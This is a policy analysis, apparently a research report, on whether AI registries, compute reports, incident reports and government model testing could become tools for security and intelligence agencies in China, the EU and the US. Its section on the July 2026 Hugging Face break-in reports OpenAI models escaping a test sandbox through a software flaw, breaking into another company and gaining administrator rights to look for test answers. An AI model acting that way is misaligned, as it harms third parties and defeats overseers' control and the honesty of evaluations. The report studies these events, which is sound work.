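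The officials who received this information weren't experts. Staff from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reportedly had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms when they met the CAC. But Sheehan and Du argued that the registry would show officials what they didn't know and provide "scaffolding" for further demands.

The demands came with chatbots, but China's 2023 rules on generative AI only repeated the existing duties to file and to assess security. Regulators therefore had no new filing rule behind them when they withheld approval in the way Loesel describes. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), the approval process began as informal discussion between companies and regulators but soon acquired pass marks. A draft standard of October 2023 proposed requiring that less than 4% of each training dataset be objectionable and that over 90% of a model's answers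 on sensitive topics, such as politics and ideology, be acceptable.

*SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a pseudonymous article by Bit Wise based partly on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024, describes two filing systems that ran side by side. The original remained largely a formality. The new one, for generative AI offered to the public, also required a company to submit its list of blocked keywords, its rules for labelling data and its test questions. The company then set up accounts so that officials could try the model before release. If they didn't like the answers, the company retrained the model and tried again, sometimes several times.

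Experts disagreed about whether this was a licence. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang pointed to lawyers' reports that many firms only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices. For chatbots, though, testing before release looks very much like licensing. According to Chambers' legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026*, by 2026 the CAC could take down public AI services that hadn't filed, and app stores had to check compliance before listing a service.

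China has registered many generative AI services under this system. Cui (2025), in China Daily, reported 64 at the end of 2023, 302 a year later and more than 490 by July 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) reported a total of 1,245 by 31 October 2026 in its notice of filings for September and October, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Local offices had registered another 955 apps and features that run on models already filed. Outsiders can't calculate a refusal rate because the CAC publishes only successful filings.

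China's experience supports the warning that a filing requirement can turn into a licensing requirement. China made this shift with hardly any change to its filing rules, but the Cyberspace Administration of China already had power over what appeared online, which California's Office of Emergency Services does not. To do the same, an American regulator would need a new power, or help from a department that already has one, such as Commerce.

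China is weaker evidence of a takeover by security agencies. In 2023 regulators briefly went back to an older security assessment that also involved the police. Bit Wise reports that the filing system that followed left enforcement to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), although the CAC still mentions working with other departments. The registry gave more power to the CAC, which is a censor. That is bad, but it didn't give the army or the intelligence services control of AI development.

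### What a registry adds when the big companies are already known

Most frontier developers are already publicly known, so supporters of oversight can reply that a security agency would learn almost nothing about them from a registry. Since 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI have also let the Commerce Department's testers examine models before release, as Loesel points out.

This reply is right about the names. Suppose that, in the earlier model, a list of five famous companies raised the chance of a takeover in a crisis from 0.40 to 0.41. Oversight would then break even by preventing about 2.4% of crises, rather than the 27% required when that chance rose to 0.55. The numbers are invented, but a list of companies everyone knows can't be much use to the NSA.

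A registry might still reveal models that a company hasn't announced. The EU requires companies to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, which can be before its release. Listing a current contact who can make decisions would also save a few hours in an emergency. Other entries go stale quickly. Scott observes that the facts states collect are typically static, and a list of a company's models from January could be badly out of date by June.

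Small developers are harder to find than large ones, and few people could name all the start-ups and university groups that train or adapt models. A security agency would usually have no reason to look for them, but it would if a model that a small team could afford to train turned out to be useful for making a biological weapon. A registry would then save weeks of searching. Many people would want the government to act in that case, but the registry would be just as useful to a government that wanted to stop small developers from competing with a favoured company.

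Open-weight developers have the most to lose from registration. Once a model's weights are public, an order to withdraw it comes too late to stop it from spreading, so a security agency that wanted to stop it would have to intervene before release. If developers had to register before release, the agency would know when to intervene and with whom. These developers may also be small teams without Anthropic's lawyers or political connections.

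How much a registry helps a security agency therefore depends largely on where its threshold is set. The thresholds in California and New York exclude almost everyone who is hard to find, and even the EU's lower one covered only about eighteen models by Epoch AI's estimates. If small models become more dangerous, regulators will have good safety reasons to lower these thresholds, but doing so will also make the list more useful to a security agency. Lawmakers could limit that by making the list hard to search, as Congress has done with federal gun records.

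A developer can move its weights to another country in an afternoon, but a building full of AI chips stays where it is, like the land on the cadastral maps Scott describes. Officials who know the building's address and owner can cut off any model running there. A registry of large chip owners would therefore help a security agency more than a list of well-known developers, unless the agency can get the same information elsewhere.

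## What would compute reports tell intelligence agencies that they do not know?

The largest data centres are visible from space, and the companies that build them need permits and often announce their plans. It is much harder to tell from outside what a lab is training in a data centre, and American law limits what American intelligence agencies may do to find out.

### The rule of 2024

The fullest American attempt at compute reporting was the rule that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security drafted under Biden's executive order and proposed in September 2024. The text, in the Federal Register (2024), set two thresholds:

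- a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations
- a cluster of chips, linked by a network faster than 300 gigabits per second, that could in theory perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second

At its theoretical top speed, a cluster at the second threshold would complete a training run at the first threshold in about 12 days. In practice it would take perhaps a month, because clusters rarely get near that speed. The bureau thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds.

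Every quarter, these companies would have emailed the bureau a notice of the runs and clusters they planned for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent them questions, with 30 days to answer, on four topics:

1. current and planned training, and how the company protected it from sophisticated attackers
2. who owned and held the model weights, and what protected them
3. the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous or faulty behaviour
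4. anything else about a model's safety and reliability, or about risks to national security

The fourth topic could cover almost anything, and the rule allowed the bureau to add others. Winter and Bullock's email every few months was only the first step. The bureau expected the whole process to take companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, or more than 300 hours each if there were 15 companies.

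The bureau based the rule on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand reports, inspect premises and take sworn testimony to find out whether American industry can support the national defence. The bureau therefore had to justify the rule in military terms, and it argued that defence contractors would need frontier models and that the government must be ready to make sure they could get them. It also carries out its industry surveys at the request of bodies such as the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security. A security agency would hardly have needed to take over this reporting system, because the system's legal purpose was already to support the national defence. The act's confidentiality terms determine how much of any one company's answers the agency could have seen.

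The rule was still unfinished in November 2024, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before the rule could take effect, but the power to ask the questions comes from the act, which the revocation did not change. The bureau had already used that power without a new regulation. On 26 January 2024, less than three months after Biden's order, it sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing such models.

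A future government could send another survey, probably faster now that the questions exist. A standing rule would therefore get it the answers only weeks or months sooner. The latest standing reports would also be up to about three months old.

### What outsiders can measure

Epoch AI tracks large AI data centres using mostly public information. According to its *Methodology*, researchers find sites through news reports, company announcements and satellite images of freshly cleared land. They tell a data centre from a warehouse by its electrical substation, backup generators and rows of cooling units.

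They then count the fans on the cooling units and measure their size, which shows how much heat the units can remove and so roughly how much power the computers draw. Permits help too, because diesel generators pollute the air and local governments often publish the paperwork. To get from power to chips, the researchers use a simple formula:

number of chips = power drawn by the computers ÷ (power per chip × overhead)

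The overhead covers the rest of the equipment, such as memory and networking. The researchers usually can't see which chips are inside, so they infer the type from estimates of what the owner has bought, assuming that chips go into service about three months after they are sold.

Epoch AI believes its power estimate for a site is within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure four times out of five. An estimate of 100 megawatts would then usually mean between about 70 and 140. Six sources gave figures from 139 to 190 megawatts for each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Some errors are bigger. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch's researchers mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was absurdly high for a building of that size.

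Coverage is a larger problem than accuracy. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Most of the sites in the database are American, so coverage of the United States is presumably better. An intelligence agency with its own satellites and a larger staff should also be able to cover more than a research group can.

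Epoch AI has used this method to study Google's data centre in Omaha. *Google Omaha* (updated in September 2026) estimates that the computers there draw 237 megawatts and that the chips can do the work of 199,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use for comparison. That computing capacity is about four times the 2024 rule's cluster threshold, if a fast enough network links all the chips. A security agency would therefore learn little new from a form that reported only that Google has a large data centre in Omaha.

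Compute reports would reveal more about medium-sized clusters than about giant ones. A cluster at the threshold, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s, would need only about 60 megawatts with Omaha's present mix of chips, and Epoch AI warns that it may miss many sites below 100 megawatts. With the more efficient chips Epoch expects at Omaha in 2028, a cluster at the threshold would need about 22 megawatts, so the reports would reveal more as chips improve.

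The other gap is who uses the chips. Epoch AI lists Omaha's user as Google DeepMind but marks this as speculative. Labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from cloud companies and often keep secret which building they use. This matters for a security takeover because an agency that wants to stop one lab's training run has to know where it is, unless it is willing to shut down every other customer in the building. Under the 2024 rule, cluster owners would have reported locations and labs their training runs, and officials could have matched the two by asking one follow-up question.

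The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* cites a more sceptical view of satellites from Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued in late 2024 that images reveal little about the number and type of chips or the power they use. They were right about the chips, which are hidden under a roof, but Epoch AI's results suggest they were too pessimistic about power. The federation's study found inconsistencies between images and official announcements for a data centre in the United Arab Emirates and for xAI's Colossus in Memphis. Compute reports are also company statements, so an agency would want satellite images to check them even if it had every report.

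### Item by item

An agency can combine satellite images with several other sources, and these vary a good deal in what they add.

| Item | Available without compute reports | What reports would add | Marginal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster location and size | Satellite images, permits, company statements | Medium-sized clusters and exact capacity | Almost none for the largest sites, moderate for others |
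| Chip purchases | Sales estimates, export licences, chipmakers' records on request | Confirmation that a buyer has assembled a cluster | Low |
| Training runs | Rumours, and estimates after release | Plans six months ahead | High |
| Test results | Published safety reports, voluntary testing | Unpublished results and failed safeguards | High without voluntary sharing |
| Security measures | General statements, some government contracts | How a company protects its weights and who holds them | High |
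| Unreleased capabilities | Voluntary testing, leaks | Early warning of dangerous abilities | High without voluntary sharing |

Of these, chip sales are the easiest to learn about from other sources. The government's records are best for exported chips, because many of them need a licence. Washington has tried to extend those records. As Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains, a Biden administration rule offered most countries larger chip quotas if they accepted strict reporting or reached an agreement with the United States. The Trump administration abandoned that rule, and in March 2026 it withdrew an early draft of a replacement that, according to Tom's Hardware, would have tied licences to planned computing capacity.

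None of this covers a Texan company that buys chips from Nvidia for a building in Texas. But so few companies make advanced AI chips that officials could learn about most large purchases by asking the chipmakers, under the Defense Production Act if necessary. Officials would learn little more by also requiring every buyer to report its purchases.

Commercial data has the same limits as satellite images. The research firm SemiAnalysis sells companies a model of the data-centre industry based partly on such images, and an agency could presumably buy it. Government agencies also buy personal information from data brokers. An agency might use that information to find a lab's engineers, but it wouldn't learn from it which AI model they planned to train next.

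Officials learn more from government contracts, but only about part of a company. A lab that sells to the Pentagon normally has to explain how it protects the systems that handle government work, and the Pentagon gets to know its staff. Officials still may not know how the lab protects its newest model on a rented cluster elsewhere.

Security measures are the most awkward item on the list. The NSA could use a description of a lab's defences to help the lab keep Chinese spies out, which is a good reason to collect it. The same description would be just as useful to an agency that planned to copy the weights, or to a foreign spy who broke into the regulator's computers. In 2024 the bureau called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public for advice on how to store it.

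### Why American labs are harder for American spies to watch

If a Chinese company were training a dangerous model, the NSA could try to read its engineers' email. Legally reading the email of an American company's engineers is much harder.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) governs spying on communications inside the United States. The government usually needs an order from a special court for each target. To get one, it must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one, and building a powerful model does not make a U.S. lab either of these.

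Section 702, which Congress added to the act in 2008, is looser but applies only to foreigners whom the government reasonably believes to be abroad. The court approves the programme's procedures for up to a year at a time but does not approve each target. The government then directs American communications companies to help it collect the targets' messages. The programme had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), from the anoni.net community.

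American companies count as "U.S. persons", according to a fact sheet from Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, so agencies may not target Anthropic or OpenAI under Section 702. They can still collect information about such a company when a foreign target "is talking to, or about" it. The FBI may then search the collected messages for an American name without a warrant. It did so 7,413 times in 2025, down from 119,383 in 2022. Such a search might turn up a lab's emails to a foreign investor, but probably not its training schedule, because the engineers who discuss the schedule mostly write to each other.

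Reports to a foreign regulator might also leak this way. American labs have to notify the European Commission's AI Office about their most capable models, and the office's officials are foreigners abroad. If the NSA were targeting one of these officials for another reason, it could collect what that official wrote about an American lab. The law forbids targeting a foreigner in order to spy on a particular person in the United States, so doing this deliberately would be legally risky.

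In 2024 Congress widened the range of companies that must help with Section 702 surveillance. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Release of 2022 FISC Opinion and Order and Related 2023 Opinion* records that the surveillance court had ruled in 2022 that one provider's services fell outside the definition of companies that must help. Congress responded by adding any service provider with access to equipment that people use, or may use, to send or store communications. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) lists the exceptions as dwellings, community facilities, places that serve food, and public accommodation such as hotels.

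Goitein (2026), a critic of the programme, testified that the change reached "a dizzying range" of American companies and organisations. The Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group, argues that everyone already knows the change can apply to data centres for cloud computing. A later amendment aimed to narrow the definition, but Restore the Fourth, a privacy group, complained that the amendment depended on a classified court opinion, so the public still couldn't tell which kind of provider Congress meant.

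The widening means that a data-centre operator may have to help the NSA read a foreign customer's messages, but it doesn't entitle the NSA to a list of the operator's chips or American tenants.

Section 702 lapsed automatically on 12 June 2026, but existing court orders remain valid until they run out (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal*, 2026). Collection can therefore continue until 17 March 2027 (Sledge, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026). Supporters want to renew the law before then by attaching it to the annual defence bill. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, criticises this plan because the next Congress would be more likely to reform the programme. The matter was still unsettled on 18 November.

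If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target whose messages it wants from an American provider. That would slow spying on a foreign lab, though the NSA could still break into the lab's networks abroad. Two Republican committee chairs have asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. The limits on spying on American labs come from other parts of the law, and the lapse doesn't loosen them.

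This is why domestic compute reports would tell American agencies more than foreign ones would. It also weakens the argument that checks on cloud customers would have helped the NSA a great deal. In January 2021, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities. The department's proposal of January 2024 would have required the companies to keep identity records for two years after an account closed, and to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department hadn't finished the rule when Biden left office. The records would have saved the NSA time, but they would mostly have concerned people it could already target.

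The legal limits on secret collection don't stop the government from asking openly for information. Executive Order 12333, which governs much American intelligence work outside FISA, lets agencies collect information about Americans if it is public or the people concerned consent. Agencies can therefore use satellite photographs and volunteered test results fairly easily. To get a training plan that a lab wants to keep private, they need to make a legal demand or obtain the plan from a civilian agency that has already made one.

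### How much the labs already volunteer

The value of compute reports on test results and unreleased capabilities depends heavily on what labs share anyway. Officials can try the models themselves as long as CAISI's agreements with the five developers and the voluntary programme of June 2026 last, which makes a written summary of a company's own tests much less useful to them.

Intelligence agencies that test a finished model still do not learn from the test what training run the company plans for next spring, where it will take place, or who can copy the weights. The company may share that too if it wants government help against foreign spies, but it can choose what to share and when to stop.

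Suppose, in the simple model of takeover risk, that voluntary sharing has already raised the chance of a takeover in a crisis from 0.40 to 0.50, and that compulsory reports would raise it to 0.55. Reporting would then have to prevent about 9% of crises to break even, compared with 27% if the labs shared nothing. These numbers, like the earlier ones, are invented, but they show why critics of compute reporting should care about the voluntary agreements too.

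Labs are most likely to stop sharing information voluntarily when they are in conflict with the government. If a company lost control of a model, it would probably tell officials which building to shut down, so a compute report would save them little time. But a company that expected the Pentagon to seize its model would consult its lawyers and stop volunteering information. If the law still required it to report, the government would know its training plans for the next six months.

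## Can incident reports become a source for intelligence agencies?

Incident reports describe what went wrong and often how, whereas compute reports describe what a company plans to do. This makes incident reports useful to anyone who wants to cause the same failure again. Suppose a company tells a regulator on Monday that a certain series of prompts gets its model to write working malware, and fixes the model on Friday. Until the fix, anyone who has read the report can use those prompts to get malware from the model.

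Software companies have had this problem for decades. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the software's maker has released a fix. Intelligence agencies need a steady supply of zero-days because each flaw loses much of its value once users install the fix. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) cites figures from the security firm Mandiant showing a gap of nine days between report and fix in 2018–2019. If companies have to report flaws sooner than that, whoever receives the reports will see flaws that attackers can still use.

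### China's 48-hour rule

In July 2021, China's internet regulator, police ministry and industry ministry issued joint rules on software flaws. Since that September, companies doing business in China have had to report flaws in their own products, and in products they use, to the industry ministry within 48 hours of discovering them. Researchers may not publish a flaw before a patch exists unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry. They also may not publish code that shows how to exploit it.

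The government enforced the rules quickly. In December 2021, regulators suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud because the company hadn't told them about a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging program. An Alibaba Cloud engineer had reported the flaw to the software's maintainers instead.

Cary and Del Rosso traced how a report can reach the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main spy agency:

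1. A company reports a flaw to the industry ministry's database.
2. The rules require the ministry to share it with the police and with CNCERT/CC, the national team that responds to computer emergencies.
3. CNCERT/CC runs a database of its own and gives partner organisations access to the reports.
4. One of those partners is the Beijing office of the MSS's 13th Bureau, which experts say has spent twenty years getting early access to software flaws.

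Another partner is Beijing Topsec, an army contractor linked to the hack of the American health insurer Anthem. Details of a flaw can therefore pass from a company's engineers to a spy agency without anyone breaking a rule or asking the company for a favour.

Cary and Del Rosso reconstructed the route from regulations and membership lists, which show who has access but not what they do with it. They also couldn't tell how long the ministry takes to pass a report on. If it takes a day or two, the MSS might have most of a week before the patch arrives, but after a month many of the flaws will be useful only against people who are slow to update.

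Some evidence suggests that the reports don't go mainly to the people who could fix the flaws. CNCERT/CC used to publish a few hundred flaws a year in industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power plants, but in 2022 it published ten. If the ministry had been telling manufacturers about these flaws, they should have been patched and then published. One foreign company also told Cary and Del Rosso that it submitted its own flaws but received no reports of flaws found by others, though this is a single anecdote.

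The MSS had a source of software flaws that didn't depend on the 2021 rules. It runs a separate database, and the 151 companies that support the database must together provide at least 1,955 flaws a year, 141 of them critical. The rules mainly added flaws that companies find in their own products or hear about privately. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) concluded that the MSS exploits flaws submitted to the government, but this could refer equally to flaws submitted to the MSS's own database or to the industry ministry's.

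The best evidence on what happened afterwards comes from Microsoft's 2022 *Digital Defense Report*, which found Chinese hacking groups using more zero-days and called this a "likely" result of the rules. Cary and Del Rosso agree with Microsoft about the danger but point out that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend. The groups may also have found or bought more flaws, or defenders may have become better at noticing them. Another possible cause is that, since 2017, China had kept its researchers away from foreign hacking contests, where they used to reveal flaws for prize money. Proving the link would require matching a flaw in the ministry's database to a later attack, but the database is open only to Chinese nationals with a Chinese phone number.

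The police helped write the rules, which included onward sharing from the start, so it would be a stretch to call this commandeering. But it does show that once a civilian ministry collects the reports, a security agency has to do little to get them.

### Europe's version

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, sets an even shorter deadline of 24 hours for manufacturers to give a first warning. Its requirement is narrower than China's because it applies only when someone is already exploiting the flaw or a severe incident has affected the product's security.

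In an open letter in October 2023, dozens of cybersecurity experts argued that the law would give many government agencies a running list of unpatched flaws, which spies could use and hackers could steal. They wanted companies to report flaws only once a fix was available, and they wanted a ban on using the reports for intelligence, surveillance or attack.

The experts got only part of what their letter asked for. Under the final law, a report goes to one national computer security team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team normally shares it at once with its counterparts in other countries where the product is on sale. In exceptional cases it may hold a report back, on grounds the European Commission set out in December 2025, and in the most sensitive cases even ENISA gets only an outline. Member governments had already been moving the reports from ENISA to national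 teams before the letter, so that change was not due to the experts alone.

The law kept the 24-hour deadline but left out the ban on offensive use. Holding back a report limits how many governments see it, but doesn't help when a national team has close ties to its own country's intelligence service. One of Spain's national teams, CCN-CERT, is part of the country's intelligence service.

The reporting duty took effect on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). The online platform for the reports still wasn't running in late June, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *With Reporting Due on 11 September 2026, ENISA's Single Reporting Platform* (2026), but it was live by the time Markovic published *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026). ENISA doesn't appear to have published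 any figures on its use. Any figures would cover less than three months, and an intelligence service that exploited a report would be unlikely to announce it.

### What AI companies must report

The AI laws are mostly about harm and loss of control, so their triggers look quite different from those for software flaws.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Serious harm to people, property, infrastructure or basic rights; serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
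| California's SB 53 | Stolen weights or loss of control that leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to get round controls and so raises that risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to California's | 72 hours, or 24 if life is in imminent danger | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

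A California report needn't contain much that would interest a hacker. The company must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description in plain language, and whether the incident involved its own internal use of a model. California's 15-day deadline is also longer than Mandiant's nine-day figure, so a company could often fix an ordinary software flaw before reporting. New York's 72-hour deadline leaves less time. The EU's code calls for a root-cause analysis, which an attacker would want to read.

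Some weaknesses in AI models also last longer than software flaws. A programmer can often fix a faulty line of code in an afternoon, but a way around a model's safeguards may work again in a slightly different form after the company retrains the model. A report of such a weakness could stay useful to a spy for months, when a similar report about ordinary software would be harmless. California's law lets the state pass its reports to the federal government, so the NSA could still obtain reports sent to the state's emergency office.

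### Who heard about the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off. The models were supposed to have no open access to the internet. They got out through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, JFrog's program for storing software packages, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test.

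| Date | Who reported | What | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 July | OpenAI | An Artifactory flaw that its models had exploited in an earlier episode | JFrog |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | A break-in by an unidentified AI agent | The public and law enforcement |
| 20 July | OpenAI | That its models were probably responsible | Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Its first account of the break-in | The public |
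| 28 July | OpenAI | The name of the program that its models had escaped through | The public |

The law enforcement report comes from The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, and most of the other dates come from the technical report OpenAI published later. OpenAI's original announcement (2026) mentions Hugging Face, the software vendor and the owners of other accounts the models had used, but no regulator. OpenAI may have told officials privately.

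California's law may not have required a report. Nobody was hurt, and the rule about deceptive models excludes behaviour that a test is designed to elicit. OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking but not an escape, so it is debatable whether the exclusion applies. New York's law wasn't yet in force.

This order of events protected quite well against spies. OpenAI told the vendor about the flaw and left the program's name out of its first public account. On 21 July it was still working with the vendor on a patch, so a full technical report to a government agency that day would have described an unpatched flaw in a program that many other companies use. The report might also have helped an agency that wanted to copy OpenAI's model weights, because the models had gained administrator rights in OpenAI's own research systems.

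It was much worse as a way of informing the public. OpenAI's monitoring detected odd behaviour by the models on 27 June, and the staff on duty advised that the test did not need to be stopped. OpenAI has since conceded that early signals could have led to a faster response. Hugging Face first had to investigate a break-in without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI chose the outside experts who reviewed its models' behaviour. A duty to report would have removed some of these decisions from OpenAI's control.

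### A clearinghouse with the NSA inside

The United States has built a channel for software flaws that AI models discover, and an intelligence agency takes part from the beginning. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for such flaws in consultation with the directors of the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps protect American networks. The clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, opened in July. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth promised "a wartime footing" in the White House's launch announcement (2026).

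Companies take part in Gold Eagle voluntarily. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) explains that it collects reports of software flaws, uses AI to sort them and sends some to a platform at Carnegie Mellon University, whose staff work with the software's makers on a fix. The Department of War sponsors the institute that runs the platform, and such institutes must fully disclose their affairs to their sponsors. That could conflict with what a company expects when it submits a report in confidence. By late July the government had published no confidentiality rules for Gold Eagle. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, says companies should keep reporting actual cybersecurity incidents through the existing channels.

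The NSA has a conflict of interest here. Fixing a flaw in a common brand of router protects American hospitals, but also any foreign ministry that the NSA is spying on through the same flaw. According to *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, until 2010 the government had no process for agencies to weigh these interests together, and the NSA's director decided whether to disclose a flaw the agency knew about. Agencies now do this through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which Recorded Future's *China’s Zero-Day Pipeline* describes as generally favouring disclosure.

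The US government still keeps some software flaws secret for its own use, which can cause serious harm. The Century Foundation recounts how the NSA's hacking tools leaked and were used in ransomware that disrupted British hospitals in 2017.

The executive order directs the clearinghouse to get flaws fixed, but neither the order nor the launch announcement forbids the NSA from exploiting a flaw in the meantime, or mentions the equities process. The NSA may be less tempted to do this than it seems. Someone outside the government already knows about each flaw and probably wants it fixed, so the flaw won't last long. The NSA can also look for flaws with its own AI models. And companies would stop sharing if they caught the agency using their reports, which would ruin a voluntary system. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* says the system's success depends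 on companies' trust.

Theft of incident reports may be the bigger danger. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, Katie Moussouris, who helped write the international standards for handling software flaws, asks why anyone would hack a thousand organisations when they could hit "one bug jackpot". A regulator's files would attract hackers for the same reason if they contained enough technical detail.

Some experts doubt that the government needed a new body at all. In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), the security executive Alex Stamos points out that Congress had given CISA the job of sharing information about flaws before the Trump administration hollowed out the agency. This partly supports the case for civilian oversight, because when a civilian agency is too weak to do a job the government wants done, the job goes to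 another body, which may have the Department of War as a partner.

### Would a civilian channel keep the spies out?

After an AI model breaks into a company, officials will want to know what happened, even if no law requires anyone to tell them. Without a civilian office to ask, they will send the police or an intelligence agency, or rely on whoever contacts them first, as they reportedly did when Amazon's chief executive warned them about Fable 5. Leicht warns that an intelligence agency can classify what it finds. A civilian investigator can publish its findings and leave out the technical details until a patch exists.

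This is a good argument for having a civilian channel, but the reports that reach China's MSS also go to a civilian ministry first. The risk depends largely on what the first report contains. If it covers only which model was involved, what harm it did and whether the danger is over, an intelligence agency learns little it can use. The details of the flaw can go to whoever can fix it, and the regulator can ask for them later. California's reports are fairly safe by that standard. The NSA would probably learn more about usable flaws from Gold Eagle, which is not run by an AI regulator.

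Until a regulator learns how a model escaped, it can't warn other companies whose systems have the same weakness, and it has to take the developer's word that the problem is fixed. When escaped models are still running on other people's networks, someone in government will need the full details that day.

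## Who uses the access that government testers have to AI labs?

Government testers often see an AI model before its release, whereas incident reports reach officials after something has gone wrong. Civilian bodies in Washington and London negotiated this early access with AI companies in 2023 and 2024, and security agencies now have much of it too. In August 2026 Tim Kosiba, the deputy director of the NSA, told a conference, "We want access to all the models". According to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026), he didn't say whether any company had given the agency an unreleased model.

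Whether this is commandeering depends on whether the agencies took over a channel that civilians had built, were invited to join it, or built their own.

| Date | Step | How security agencies got a role |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | The NSA announces its AI Security Center | Built their own |
| August 2024 | The US AI Safety Institute signs agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | None in the agreements themselves |
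| November 2024 | The institute sets up a task force on national security | Invited in |
| February 2025 | Britain renames its institute | Invited in, as they had been since 2023 |
| June 2025 | The US institute becomes CAISI | Invited in, as CAISI's work shifts towards security |
| By April 2026 | The NSA uses Anthropic's Mythos Preview | Separate arrangement with the company |
| May 2026 | CAISI signs with three more developers | Invited further in |
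| June 2026 | Executive Order 14409 | Built their own, on the president's orders |
| Autumn 2026 | CAISI gets a new name and closer ties to the White House | No new role for a security agency |

### From safety to security

In November 2023, the Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards. Agreements made in 2024 let the institute examine major new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements didn't require the institute to tell the public what it found.

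The task force that followed, called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), included the Defense Department, the NSA, the Energy Department and its national laboratories, and the Department of Homeland Security. The civilian institute chaired it and had good reason to invite these agencies, because someone who has never seen classified weapons research can't easily tell whether a model's answer about a nuclear device is dangerous or nonsense.

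The NSA announced its own AI Security Center before the civilian institute existed. In an October 2024 memorandum, President Biden told that centre to develop fast, classified tests of how well models could hack, and made the civilian institute the companies' main contact for voluntary testing. So NSA and civilian testers worked side by side from early on, and the civilians held the relationships with the labs.

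In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI, dropping the word "safety." The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) treats the renaming as a sign of the administration's embrace of AI development. CAISI kept testing, and was to concentrate on risks such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons and to coordinate with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

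The centre's later work fits that description. In October 2026 the company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it had developed with the centre. The answers could be used for good or harm. The government chose the subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the questions and found that they mostly answered even when they recognised a possible harmful use.

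The agreements of May 2026 widened this access. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, evaluators from across the government may take part in the tests, the agreements support testing in classified settings, and developers often supply models with safeguards reduced or removed. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. An NSA specialist could therefore test an unreleased model under a civilian agreement, without the NSA having to negotiate access itself. The Commerce Department's announcement of the agreements later disappeared from its website. Reuters could not establish why, according to its report in ARY News, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*.

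A company can limit testing access, though, by letting officials question a model only on its own servers and cutting them off when the test ends. An agency that wanted to use the model every day would need more permanent access.

### Britain's institute

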